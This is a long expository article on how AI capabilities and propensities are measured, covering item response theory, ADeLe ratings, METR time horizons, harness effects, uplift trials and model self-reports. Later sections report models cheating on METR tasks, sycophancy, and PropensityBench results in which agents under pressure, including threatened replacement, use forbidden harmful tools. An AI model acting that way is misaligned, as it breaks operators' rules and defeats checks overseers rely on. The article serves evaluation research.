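Voudouris and colleagues object to this approach when it has no theory of what makes tasks difficult. Without one, a question counts as difficult because many models failed it, and a model counts as capable because it passed questions that other models failed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index in similar terms, with capable models being those that score well on difficult benchmarks, and difficult benchmarks being those on which capable models cannot score highly.

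Because of this circularity, the method does not show which features make a question difficult. Two questions with the same $b$ may be difficult for unrelated reasons, and nobody can use $b$ to write another equally difficult question. The estimates also depend on which models were in the pool. Voudouris and colleagues think they therefore do not measure a disposition, because a model's dispositions cannot change when somebody tests a different model.

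The best defence of defining capability and difficulty through each other is that the definitions could have failed to fit the data. Ho and colleagues described 1,324 scores using 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. They fixed two of these numbers by convention and fitted the other 253, about one for every five scores. If models had no general level of capability, those good at one benchmark would have been no better than average at others, and no choice of 253 numbers would have fitted well. The formula mostly did fit, and the cases where it failed were informative.

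Ho and colleagues also checked their values against data not used in the fit, the *time horizons* published by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a given success rate. They used about 60% of the models to find the relationship and the rest to check it, and report that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both numbers rise with each generation of models and would correlate for that reason alone. But scores on single benchmarks also rise over time, and the median benchmark with enough data accounted for only 62%.

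The complaint about the pool of models has a partial answer too. If one number describes each model, adding models to the pool should only make the estimates of benchmark difficulty more precise. The domain-specific index shows that an evaluator can then keep those difficulties fixed while measuring a model again. But one number does not fully describe a model. Suppose most models in the pool are good at coding and poor with images. The method will rate coding benchmarks as easy and image benchmarks as hard. If many models with the opposite strengths then join the pool, those ratings will change, and so will the estimated capability of an old model that nobody has retested. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much the second dimension matters, which seems to be little for ranking models broadly but may be a lot for comparing two models of similar strength.

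The reply doesn't help with a new question, because the index cannot predict whether a model will solve a problem until other models have tried it. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the fault lies in how AI researchers use item response theory, not in the theory itself. Psychologists who study memory, for example, can predict from theory, without first counting people's failures, that a list will be harder to recall if the distracting items are the same words in a different order.

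### Rating the questions first

Zhou and colleagues use the second way of finding difficulties, rating every question before looking at any model's answers. Their framework is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain that it suits AI better than it would suit people because language models can cheaply apply a written rating scheme to thousands of questions, and a model under test will answer that many, which few people would.

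Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover less interesting sources of difficulty: *atypicality*, or how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and *volume*, or how long it takes to work through. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each question is to guess. Each rubric gives a question a level from 0 to 5, with no upper limit on the difficulty that level 5 covers. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved may be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

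The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every rubric. A question is at level $l$ if about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer it. More exactly, $l$ should be the lowest level at which at least 95% of random groups of $10^l$ people would contain somebody who gets the question right. (The paper says "highest", but larger groups would also meet the threshold, so there would be no highest level.) Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb when writing the rubrics and did not check it by giving the questions to thousands of people.

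GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the ratings they reached, averaging 0.86 on an index where anything over 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3 did nearly as well, so the ratings do not depend on using one particular model. People who had not helped to write the rubrics might have agreed less with the models' ratings.

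To find a model's ability on one rubric, the evaluator selects questions at each level whose demands on the other rubrics are no higher than that level. This is meant to prevent a model from failing a level 3 natural science question because it also requires level 5 logic. The evaluator then calculates the success rate at each level and fits a falling curve through the points. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

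The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues illustrates this with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, on knowledge of natural science. The model got 62% of the selected questions right, and its measured ability was 4.3. The selection included 699 questions at level 5. Repeating each of those 500 times would make the test harder and lower the average score to below 40%. The success rate at level 5, the curve and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same, because they don't depend on how many questions there are at each level.

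A measured ability still depends on which questions are at each level, just as two laboratories' figures for two-digit sums depend on how many of the sums need carrying. Zhou and colleagues call ability profiles invariant to the difficulty of the chosen questions, which is too strong if questions at the same level can differ like this. In one chart caption, they describe the values only as more robust, in expectation. There are also few good questions at level 5 or above, so an ability of 6 or 7 is an extrapolation.

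Voudouris and colleagues should be happier with this method, since it fixes difficulty in advance and needs only one model's results. (José Hernández-Orallo is an author of both papers.) An ability of 4.3 does not depend on how other AI systems did, but it still depends on a human population, because the unit is based on how few people can answer. People are a more stable reference group than AI models because they change much more slowly, but they may be the wrong one for some tasks. Hardly anybody who can add would find a sum harder after learning a new set of numerals, yet Reddy and colleagues found that large models lost most of their accuracy when the numerals were unfamiliar.

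### Predicting the next question

If the ratings capture what makes questions difficult, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor that used only a question's ratings. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model had got right than to one it had got wrong. Random guessing would score 50%.

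| Questions to predict | Correct ordering from ratings |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 81% |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 75% |

Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the full text of the questions. It did about as well on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new tasks and lower still on new benchmarks. Predictions based on a model's average accuracy give every question the same probability of a correct answer, so they rank questions no better than chance. These results are good evidence that the ratings capture something that matters. They are less direct evidence for the ability scores, because the predictor does not use the 18 abilities and can combine the ratings in any way that works. The 75% result also leaves much to be explained by features that the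 rubrics miss.

The ratings also explain the four scores at the start of this section. A typical GSM8K question is at level 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logic, while the DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 and 4.3. Typical OlymMATH Hard questions are at level 4 or even 5 on some rubrics. GPQA requires less difficult reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science, and the model did slightly worse on it. These explanations support predictions about a changed model. Zhou and colleagues would expect the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score to drop only slightly if its quantitative ability fell to 3, but to drop a lot if that ability fell to 1.

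### Do benchmarks measure what their names promise?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property its designers claim it measures. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which nearly half were meant to measure something researchers had not defined or did not agree on. Fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons between models.

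Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to check this. They call a benchmark *sensitive* to an ability if its questions have an average level of at least 2 on the rubric for that ability and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they cover a range of difficulty. They call it *specific* if the average is below 2 on every rubric it is not meant to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but it was sensitive only to the ability to find details in a text. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning was sensitive to knowledge of applied and social science instead. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about when events happened, was sensitive only to everyday knowledge.

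The verdicts depend partly on the thresholds. A test of only level 4 logic questions would have a standard deviation of zero and fail the sensitivity check, although it might be an excellent way to find out whether a model can do level 4 logic. A score on MedCalcBench should not count as a score for calculation, and its designers would concede this if they replied that medical calculation requires finding details in a patient's notes. A paper that averaged that score with scores on other "mathematics" benchmarks would mix two abilities in proportions that nobody chose.

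### Difficulty in working hours

METR's time horizon uses a demand that needs no rubric. Kwa and colleagues at METR, who introduced it in 2025, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and ran models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve of the form

$$P = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\bigr),$$

where $t$ is how long a task takes a person and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. This is the two-parameter formula again, with $\ln h$ as the model's level and $\ln t$ as the task's difficulty, except that the slope $\beta$ now belongs to the model. The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model has even odds on a four-hour task. It succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task and 20% of the time on a sixteen-hour one.

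Working time has the advantages that Voudouris and colleagues ask for in a measure of difficulty. METR can determine it before any model attempts the task, and everybody understands the unit. It can also make an abstract scale easier to interpret. Under the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, GPT-4 has a horizon of just under four minutes and GPT-5 has one of about three hours. Each extra unit on their scale multiplies the horizon by 40.

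But time is only one demand, and tasks can take people longer for different reasons. ADeLe's volume rubric is also based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, and Zhou and colleagues class volume as *extraneous* because a question can take longer without requiring more ability. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. It takes ten times as long as one addition and requires no better grasp of arithmetic, but a model that gets each sum right 93% of the time will fail it about half the time. Reliability over many steps is a valuable ability, and may be the one that matters most for an AI agent. But the horizon does not show whether a model makes occasional slips in long tasks or cannot do the hard step in the middle.

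A four-hour horizon also does not measure how long the model itself takes, and it does not automatically apply to other kinds of work. A model might manage a four-hour programming task with a clear test of success but fail at a twenty-minute task that requires reading a floor plan. A task's measured length can also depend heavily on which people are timed, since an engineer who knows a codebase may finish in an hour what takes a skilled newcomer a day.

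### One model, two harnesses

All these methods try to separate the system from the questions, but they do not separate the weights from the prompt, tools, token budget and scaffold, which can make as much difference as the questions do. Ho and colleagues list models under names such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)", where "64K" is the number of tokens the model could use for reasoning, so their capability values describe the weights together with a budget. Many of their scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models.

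In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments in which the player must work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. The foundation ran Astra with two different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a benchmark. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task.

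Which number describes the model depends on what the reader wants to know. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models because every model gets the same harness. This is fair in that respect, but it may still favour models that happen to suit the harness. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra's weights make possible. Harding and Sharadin require success under only one suitable set of background conditions, and the adapter supplied one.

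This holds only if the adapter left the solving to the model, which a calculator in the scaffold would not do. An evaluator could investigate this by running the same adapter with a much weaker model. If the weaker model also scored close to 100%, the adapter would be doing most of the solving. If it still failed nearly everything, the adapter would be more like a pair of glasses, which help a person see the text but don't read it for them. The distinction hardly matters to someone buying a product that includes the adapter, for whom 99.9% is the relevant number.

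Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. The weights, tasks and harness are the same in each case, but the scoring rule changes the behaviour $v$ whose probability METR is estimating, which can be either passing the automatic check or doing the task as its designers intended. A manager who wants to hand over a day's programming cares whether the model does the task as intended, while a security team may care more about whether it can get past the check.

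The two larger figures also have a technical problem. METR had said in May that its tasks could not support reliable measurements above 16 hours, and it did not regard the June estimates as robust. With few long tasks, there is almost no data to constrain the far end of the fitted curve, so a handful of runs can move the 50% point by days. It would be a mistake to assume that one of the three figures in the range is the correct measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability.

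### What a failure shows

Because background conditions matter so much, success and failure are not equally informative. If a model reliably succeeds in one harness, it can do the task in that harness. If it fails, it may still succeed in another. In symbols, let $T$ be the set of background conditions that the evaluators tried, and let $P(s \mid t, B)$ be the model's success rate when it tries the task under conditions $B$. Then

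$$\max_{B \in T} P(s \mid t, B) \;\le\; \max_{B} P(s \mid t, B).$$

The left side is the best result the evaluators found, and the right side is the best that anybody could find. Evaluators can raise the left side by searching harder, which they call *elicitation*, but they can't show directly that it has reached the right side. Someone who tested GPT-3 only without solved examples could have concluded that it could barely do four-digit sums.

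If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 3%, but its success rate could be higher with a different prompt or a larger token budget. The model may also have been able to do the task but refused, in which case the result is evidence about its propensities.

Failures can still be strong evidence of a model's limits if they fit a pattern. Suppose a model solves nearly all the questions at level 1 of some rubric, half at level 3 and almost none at level 5. Its failures at level 5 look like a real limit, because its success declined gradually as the demand rose. If the same model failed a batch of level 1 questions, an evaluator should first suspect the setup, perhaps an odd answer format or a tool that did not load. A single average hides this difference. A demand curve gives a fairer number and also helps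 evaluators decide which failures to investigate.

Evaluators can use the same idea to assess tasks that are too dangerous to test. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails. An evaluator could find harmless tasks that make the same demands as planning a cyberattack, measure how success changes as those demands increase, and extrapolate. They admit that the hard part is finding demands that the harmless and dangerous tasks share. If the dangerous task needs an obscure skill that the harmless ones do not, the extrapolation will overestimate the danger. If the harmless tasks lack a cue that makes the model more careful, evaluators can't predict the direction of the error.

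Successes also need checking, because a model may have seen the answers during training or found a way around the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did. An evaluator can safely infer that the model has the capability only after ruling out such explanations.

### What people can do with a model

For some risks, what matters is whether the model makes its *users* more capable. An uplift trial measures this by giving a task to two similar groups of people, of which only one has the model. The uplift is

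$$U = P(s \mid \text{people with the model}) - P(s \mid \text{similar people without it}).$$

Hong and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in a biology laboratory and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either mid-2025 language models or ordinary internet access only. The tasks together represented the steps of a virology workflow. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core of the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the group without, or about four people against five. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

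So few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a useful amount of help. Still, any advantage in the trial was far smaller than one might have guessed from how well such models answer written biology questions. A model can correctly describe each step and still be of little use to someone who cannot tell which step has gone wrong or does not know what to ask.

Voudouris and colleagues object that uplift tests measure the people at least as much as the AI, because the result depends on the people's skills, motivation, team size and knowledge of how to get around a model's refusals. Random assignment partly answers this objection by making the two groups similar on average, so a large enough difference between them must come from having the model. But $U$ is still not a property of the model, because the same weights could give a different $U$ with another group of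 people. Experts might gain little because they already know the information the model would provide, or they might gain more than novices because they can spot its mistakes.

An uplift trial measures people, model and task together, just as the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 measures a model and an adapter together. A company or government deciding whether to release a model may well need the trial's result more than it needs $\theta$. But it cannot extend that result to the next model by comparing benchmark scores, because those scores don't show how much a better model improves what a novice can do, which is why the trial was needed. The models that companies released in 2026 are considerably stronger than those Hong and colleagues tested, and measuring how much they help novices in a laboratory would take another trial.

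## How propensity evaluations measure tendencies

Too much or too little of a tendency can make a model worse at a task, whereas capability evaluations are based on the assumption that more of an ability never does. An investment adviser can turn down good opportunities by being too cautious or lose the client's money by being reckless. Similarly, a model can mislead people by offering opinions on subjects it does not understand, or be useless because it never commits itself. The item response formula cannot describe such cases because its probability of success only rises with the level $\theta$. If an evaluator used it to score questions about risk, a timid model and a reckless one could make the same number of mistakes and receive the same level.

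### Too little and too much

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question two limits instead of a single difficulty. A model will probably answer correctly if its tendency lies between the lower limit $b_l$ and the upper limit $b_u$, which they call the ideal band, and will probably fail if it lies outside. In one example, the model chooses between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, they put this question's band between −3 and 1, so a slightly overcautious model would take the 10 dollars, but only an extremely reckless one would choose the 1% chance of 500 dollars.

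Their formula multiplies two logistic curves, one that rises as $\theta$ passes the lower limit and one that falls as it passes the upper limit:

$$P = \frac{\sigma\bigl(a'(\theta-b_l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a'(b_u-\theta)\bigr)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r=\frac{b_u-b_l}{2}, \qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1.$$

Here $r$ is half the width of the band, and $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. The denominator and the adjusted slope $a'$ correct for narrow bands. Without them, a model in the exact middle of the band from 0 to 1 would succeed only 39% of the time when $a=1$. But a model can still get a question right every time when the band is narrow. Suppose it has to choose between a red pot with 100 dollars and a blue pot with 101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but a model without that preference can choose correctly every time. With the corrections, the probability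 of success is always 1 in the middle of the band and stays close to one half at the limits.

For a band from −2 to 4 with $a=1$, $r$ is 3, $a'$ is about 1.40 and dividing by the denominator raises the product by about 3%. This gives:

| Tendency $\theta$ | Rising curve | Falling curve | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

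The curve is symmetrical, so a model at 3.5 would also succeed 69% of the time, and evaluators could not distinguish it from the model at −1.5 using this question alone. A second question with a band from −3 to 1 separates them, since the model at −1.5 would answer it correctly 98% of the time and the model at 3.5 only 2%. Evaluators therefore need questions with many different bands. They then look for the value of $\theta$ that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

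In this model, a capability is a property that a system cannot have too much of, so the capability formula is the special case in which $b_u$ goes to infinity. In that limit, $a'$ approaches $a$, and the falling curve and the denominator both approach 1. This leaves $\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))$, the two-parameter formula with difficulty $b_l$.

On a particular question, a propensity can behave just like a capability. One test question offers a researcher a guaranteed 500 dollars, a guaranteed 400 dollars, or a 75.2% chance of 515 dollars. No amount of risk aversion leads to the wrong answer here. The shape of the curve for one question is therefore not enough to show which kind of disposition the question tests.

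Describing each question only by the midpoint of its band would be simpler, but it would hide the difference between questions that require a perfectly neutral model and questions that have nothing to do with the tendency, because both kinds of band are centred on zero. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used midpoints instead of bands, predictions of which questions a model would get right on unfamiliar benchmarks became slightly worse.

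### Twelve models, seven prompts

One study measured four tendencies in twelve models: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company over solitude, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. It tested each tendency with about 350 multiple-choice questions, which were easy so that mistakes would mostly reflect bias rather than lack of ability. In one colour question, a buyer chooses between a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue car that does 14.9 and a yellow car that does 21.2. GPT-4.1 used a written rubric to assign each question a band, which was −2 to 2 for this one.

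Every model answered the questions under seven system prompts and again with no system prompt. The prompts ranged from −3 (an absolute preference in one direction) to +3 (an absolute preference in the other), with 0 as neutral. The +2 prompt for risk aversion, for example, was an instruction to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value.

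Most of the measured tendencies followed the prompts closely. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9. All twelve models reached this threshold on colour, eleven on risk and ten on ultracrepidarianism, but only four on introversion.

The lowest correlation was 0.12, for Nvidia's Nemotron on introversion. Nearly all of the failure comes from a single measurement, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe Nemotron as resisting the prompts. When prompted to be extremely introverted, Nemotron scored as strongly extraverted, at 2.74. Without that result, its correlation would be about 0.9. Three other models also scored as extraverted under the same prompt, though two of those estimates have margins of error too large for them to mean much. This may be because the method uses only whether answers are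 right or wrong. A model that fails nearly every question could be far below the bands or far above them, and the fit may place it on the wrong side.

Prompts can also move some models much less than others, even when the correlation is high. On colour, GPT-4o moved from −2.83 to 2.85 and a small Qwen model moved only from −1.25 to 1.21, yet both had correlations above 0.95. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 on ultracrepidarianism, but even the strongest prompt to give unfounded opinions left it at −0.18, slightly on the prudent side. The model may have resisted the prompt or been unable to follow it.

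The bands also helped predict which questions models would get right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained predictors on six existing benchmarks, first with ratings of the abilities each question needs and then with propensity bands added. They scored the predictors with AUROC, the same measure of correct ordering that Zhou and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 1. When the predictor had already seen questions from the same benchmarks, the bands raised AUROC by 0.0015, which was not significant (p = 0.38). On a benchmark left out of training, they raised it by 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with gains for ten of the twelve models.

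The gain is small, but these benchmarks were not designed to test tendencies, and a model has few chances to show introversion on a law school admission test. The gain also supports the bands more than the measured values of $\theta$, because the predictors used ratings of the questions, not the models' propensity scores.

### Does a steerable model have a tendency of its own?

If one paragraph of instructions can make a model cautious or reckless, it is unclear what it means to call that model risk-averse. Harding and Sharadin say a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one suitable set of background conditions. That standard does not help here, because most of these twelve models would count as both risk-averse and risk-seeking.

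An evaluator might instead treat the behaviour without a system prompt as the model's own, although leaving out the prompt is also a choice of background conditions. The twelve models do differ in this condition, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, for instance, both leaned towards red by more than a point. But the results can be odd. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, which is extremely risk-seeking, yet it scored 1.33 with the neutral prompt and only −0.27 with the prompt that demanded as much risk as possible. Its default was outside the range that the seven prompts produced. Perhaps having a system prompt at all makes Llama 3.2 more careful, or perhaps a single number describes its choices badly, since the fits for all three conditions were poor.

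The model's whole pattern of responses to prompts is a better candidate for its own property, and any copy of its weights would share that pattern. Steerability is then itself a disposition, and developers may care about it a good deal. The model's default behaviour is one point in the pattern, and it is important because most system prompts do not mention risk or introversion. For a company selling a product with a fixed system prompt, the relevant tendency is the one the model shows with that prompt.

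### Persons and situations

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Gordon Allport, an early trait theorist, held that a trait shows itself in different actions in different situations. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) illustrates his view with an agreeable person who might comfort a friend on one occasion and accept a compromise on another, which are different actions that serve the same function. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits poorly predict what somebody will do in a particular situation.

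Later critics of the idea of character traits, known as situationists, pointed to experiments in which trivial features of the surroundings changed how people behaved. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) mentions findings that the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Defenders of character traits have usually replied either that such experiments are unsound or that a realistic account of traits should allow for the effects of the situation.

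Mischel himself came to a view of the second kind in 1995, when he and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a person has a stable pattern of *if–then* relations between situations and behaviour. Imagine two children who are equally aggressive on average. One hits back when other children tease him but accepts being told off by adults, while the other does the reverse. Their average scores don't show this difference. If each child behaves the same way whenever the same kind of situation comes up, the variation between situations is part of his personality, even though it looks like inconsistency.

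An if–then pattern is a behavioural profile, with the context as the "if" and the probability of each behaviour as the "then". *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) describes a view on which a model's personality is a probability distribution with a mean and a spread. This view leaves out which situations go with which behaviour. We need to know that to predict what either of the two children will do next, since they could have the same mean and spread.

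Repeating a test on a model with frozen weights establishes very little, because the model will show the same pattern whenever it gets the same inputs under the same conditions. Seeing the same pattern in a child in June and again in August is more informative, because children change. For a model, testers need to check whether the pattern extends to *new* inputs that fit the same description. If a model gives in to angry users in 50 test conversations, for example, they should test it with angry users who phrase things differently or are angry about something else. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) provides some evidence that similar situations have similar effects inside models, reporting that different questions on the same topic tended to produce similar internal activity. Most research on model personality, however, has started by asking the model about itself, which is easier.

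### What models report about themselves

Researchers often give language models the questionnaires that psychologists use on people, especially those for the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. To measure sycophancy, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion to see whether it changed its answer. To measure risk-taking, they used a game in which the player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties.

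Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would suggest, when chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made the questionnaire answers much more consistent, but the models' descriptions of themselves still did not predict their behaviour.

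These results are weaker evidence against stable tendencies than they first appear. A model could have a consistent link between agreeableness and risk-taking that runs the opposite way from the human one. The Big Five may also be the wrong instrument, since broad traits predict particular actions badly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, puts the usual correlation for humans at no more than about 0.20.

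The follow-up used questions about the specific behaviour in the task, such as whether you intend to turn cards over carefully in this game, rather than general Big Five questions, such as whether you are a cautious person. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. For each model, they varied settings such as the system prompt and the policy described in the questions, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed along with its self-report.

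When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, excluding implicit bias. This is similar to results for people. The correlation was highest for honesty (0.67) and lowest for the card game (0.22). For each of these tasks, the best Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Models also differed widely. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.75 across the tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53, so its behaviour tended to move in the opposite direction from its answers.

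On implicit bias, the overall correlation between models' stated intentions and their behaviour was −0.59. Models that stated a firmer intention to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected something like this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Stated intentions could still help predict behaviour, since the negative correlation was strong, but anyone who took them at face value would have been badly misled.

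When a model answers a questionnaire and performs a task in the same conversation, a good correlation between its answers and its behaviour may just mean that the questionnaire changed the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. When they moved the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations, the correlation held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. They also checked whether each behaviour repeated from one setup to the other, and found that implicit bias did so almost perfectly, honesty partly, and sycophancy not at all. No questionnaire could have predicted sycophancy under those conditions, however truthful the answers. Sycophancy seems to depend on what else is in the conversation, including a questionnaire that the tester considered neutral.

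The questionnaires may also perform poorly because they use human concepts. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things AI models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary responses for the same qualities.

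Repeating the questionnaire gave almost identical results, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. But the average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Disagreement among the raters does not explain this, because they agreed most about how guarded the models were, and the correlation with self-reports on that quality was −0.14. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but how verbose a model said it was had almost no relation to how many words it wrote.

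Most of Contreras's items were statements such as "I tend to...", but some described a situation and offered four possible responses. If both formats measured the same tendencies, they should have ranked the models similarly, but the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.067. Each tendency had twenty statements but only five situations, so chance may have hidden a modest relationship, though a strong one would have shown up. The near-perfect agreement between runs therefore shows only that the models answered the same items in the same way, and is not evidence of a trait.

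Using another AI model to check the answers could hide the problem. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who relied on AI judges alone would have thought this part of the questionnaire worked well.

### Forbidden tools

Since self-reports are so unreliable, evaluators who worry about dangerous tendencies prefer to watch what models do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests models as agents in 979 simulated scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and AI systems that copy or protect themselves. The agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. One is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would do. The tools are simulated, so the test does not depend on whether the model could carry out a cyberattack without them.

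Every time the agent uses the safe tool properly, the tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault is in the background system, not in anything the agent did. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, which apply one of six kinds of pressure. For example, a deadline may shrink from months to minutes, or the agent may learn that its operators plan to replace it or that hardly anybody is checking its actions. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems up to board members. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

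Sehwag and colleagues also ran a version in which the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name. In one scenario, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool still did the same thing, and the agent received the same warnings about it. The table gives the scores for six of the twelve models and the average for all twelve, in percent.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless name |
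|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash have practically the same score, and an evaluator who tested them only this way would have called them equally safe. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 uses the forbidden tool in about an eighth of scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash in more than three-quarters. Giving the tool a harmless name also nearly quadruples Claude Sonnet 4's score but makes almost no difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

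When asked directly, the models correctly answered that the forbidden tool was off limits in more than 99% of cases. Unlike a personality questionnaire, this kind of self-report concerns a rule rather than the model's own habits, but it was just as poor a guide to behaviour. General ability did not predict the scores either, with a correlation of about 0.10.

Some of the increase in the table may come from agents having more chances to use the forbidden tool, rather than from pressure. Under pressure, an agent goes through up to thirteen stages, each with as many as twelve turns, and a single use of the tool at any stage counts. Without pressure, it has only the first stage. The score can therefore rise but not fall as the messages continue, even if the agent ignores them. If a model had an independent 3.7% chance of using the tool at each stage, and pressure made no difference, its score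 would still reach about 39% after thirteen stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored far higher, so something about the later stages probably did affect it. Claude's increase from 3.6% to 12.2% could come from the extra chances alone.

Sehwag and colleagues report that for some models, including GPT-4o, over 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. This suggests that the messages helped prompt the calls, although if an agent had given up, any new message might have led it to try something else. An equally long run with neutral messages would help separate the effect of pressure from that of time and repeated failure.

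The test also removes the effect of ability less completely than intended. An agent usually has to collect information from other tools before it can use the safe tool, while the forbidden tool needs no input. A weak agent might therefore choose the forbidden tool partly because it is easier to use. And since the safe tool always fails, the agent must choose between breaking a rule and leaving the job unfinished. The test therefore measures something useful, but narrower than a general inclination to misuse dangerous tools.

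### Is the test measuring the scenario?

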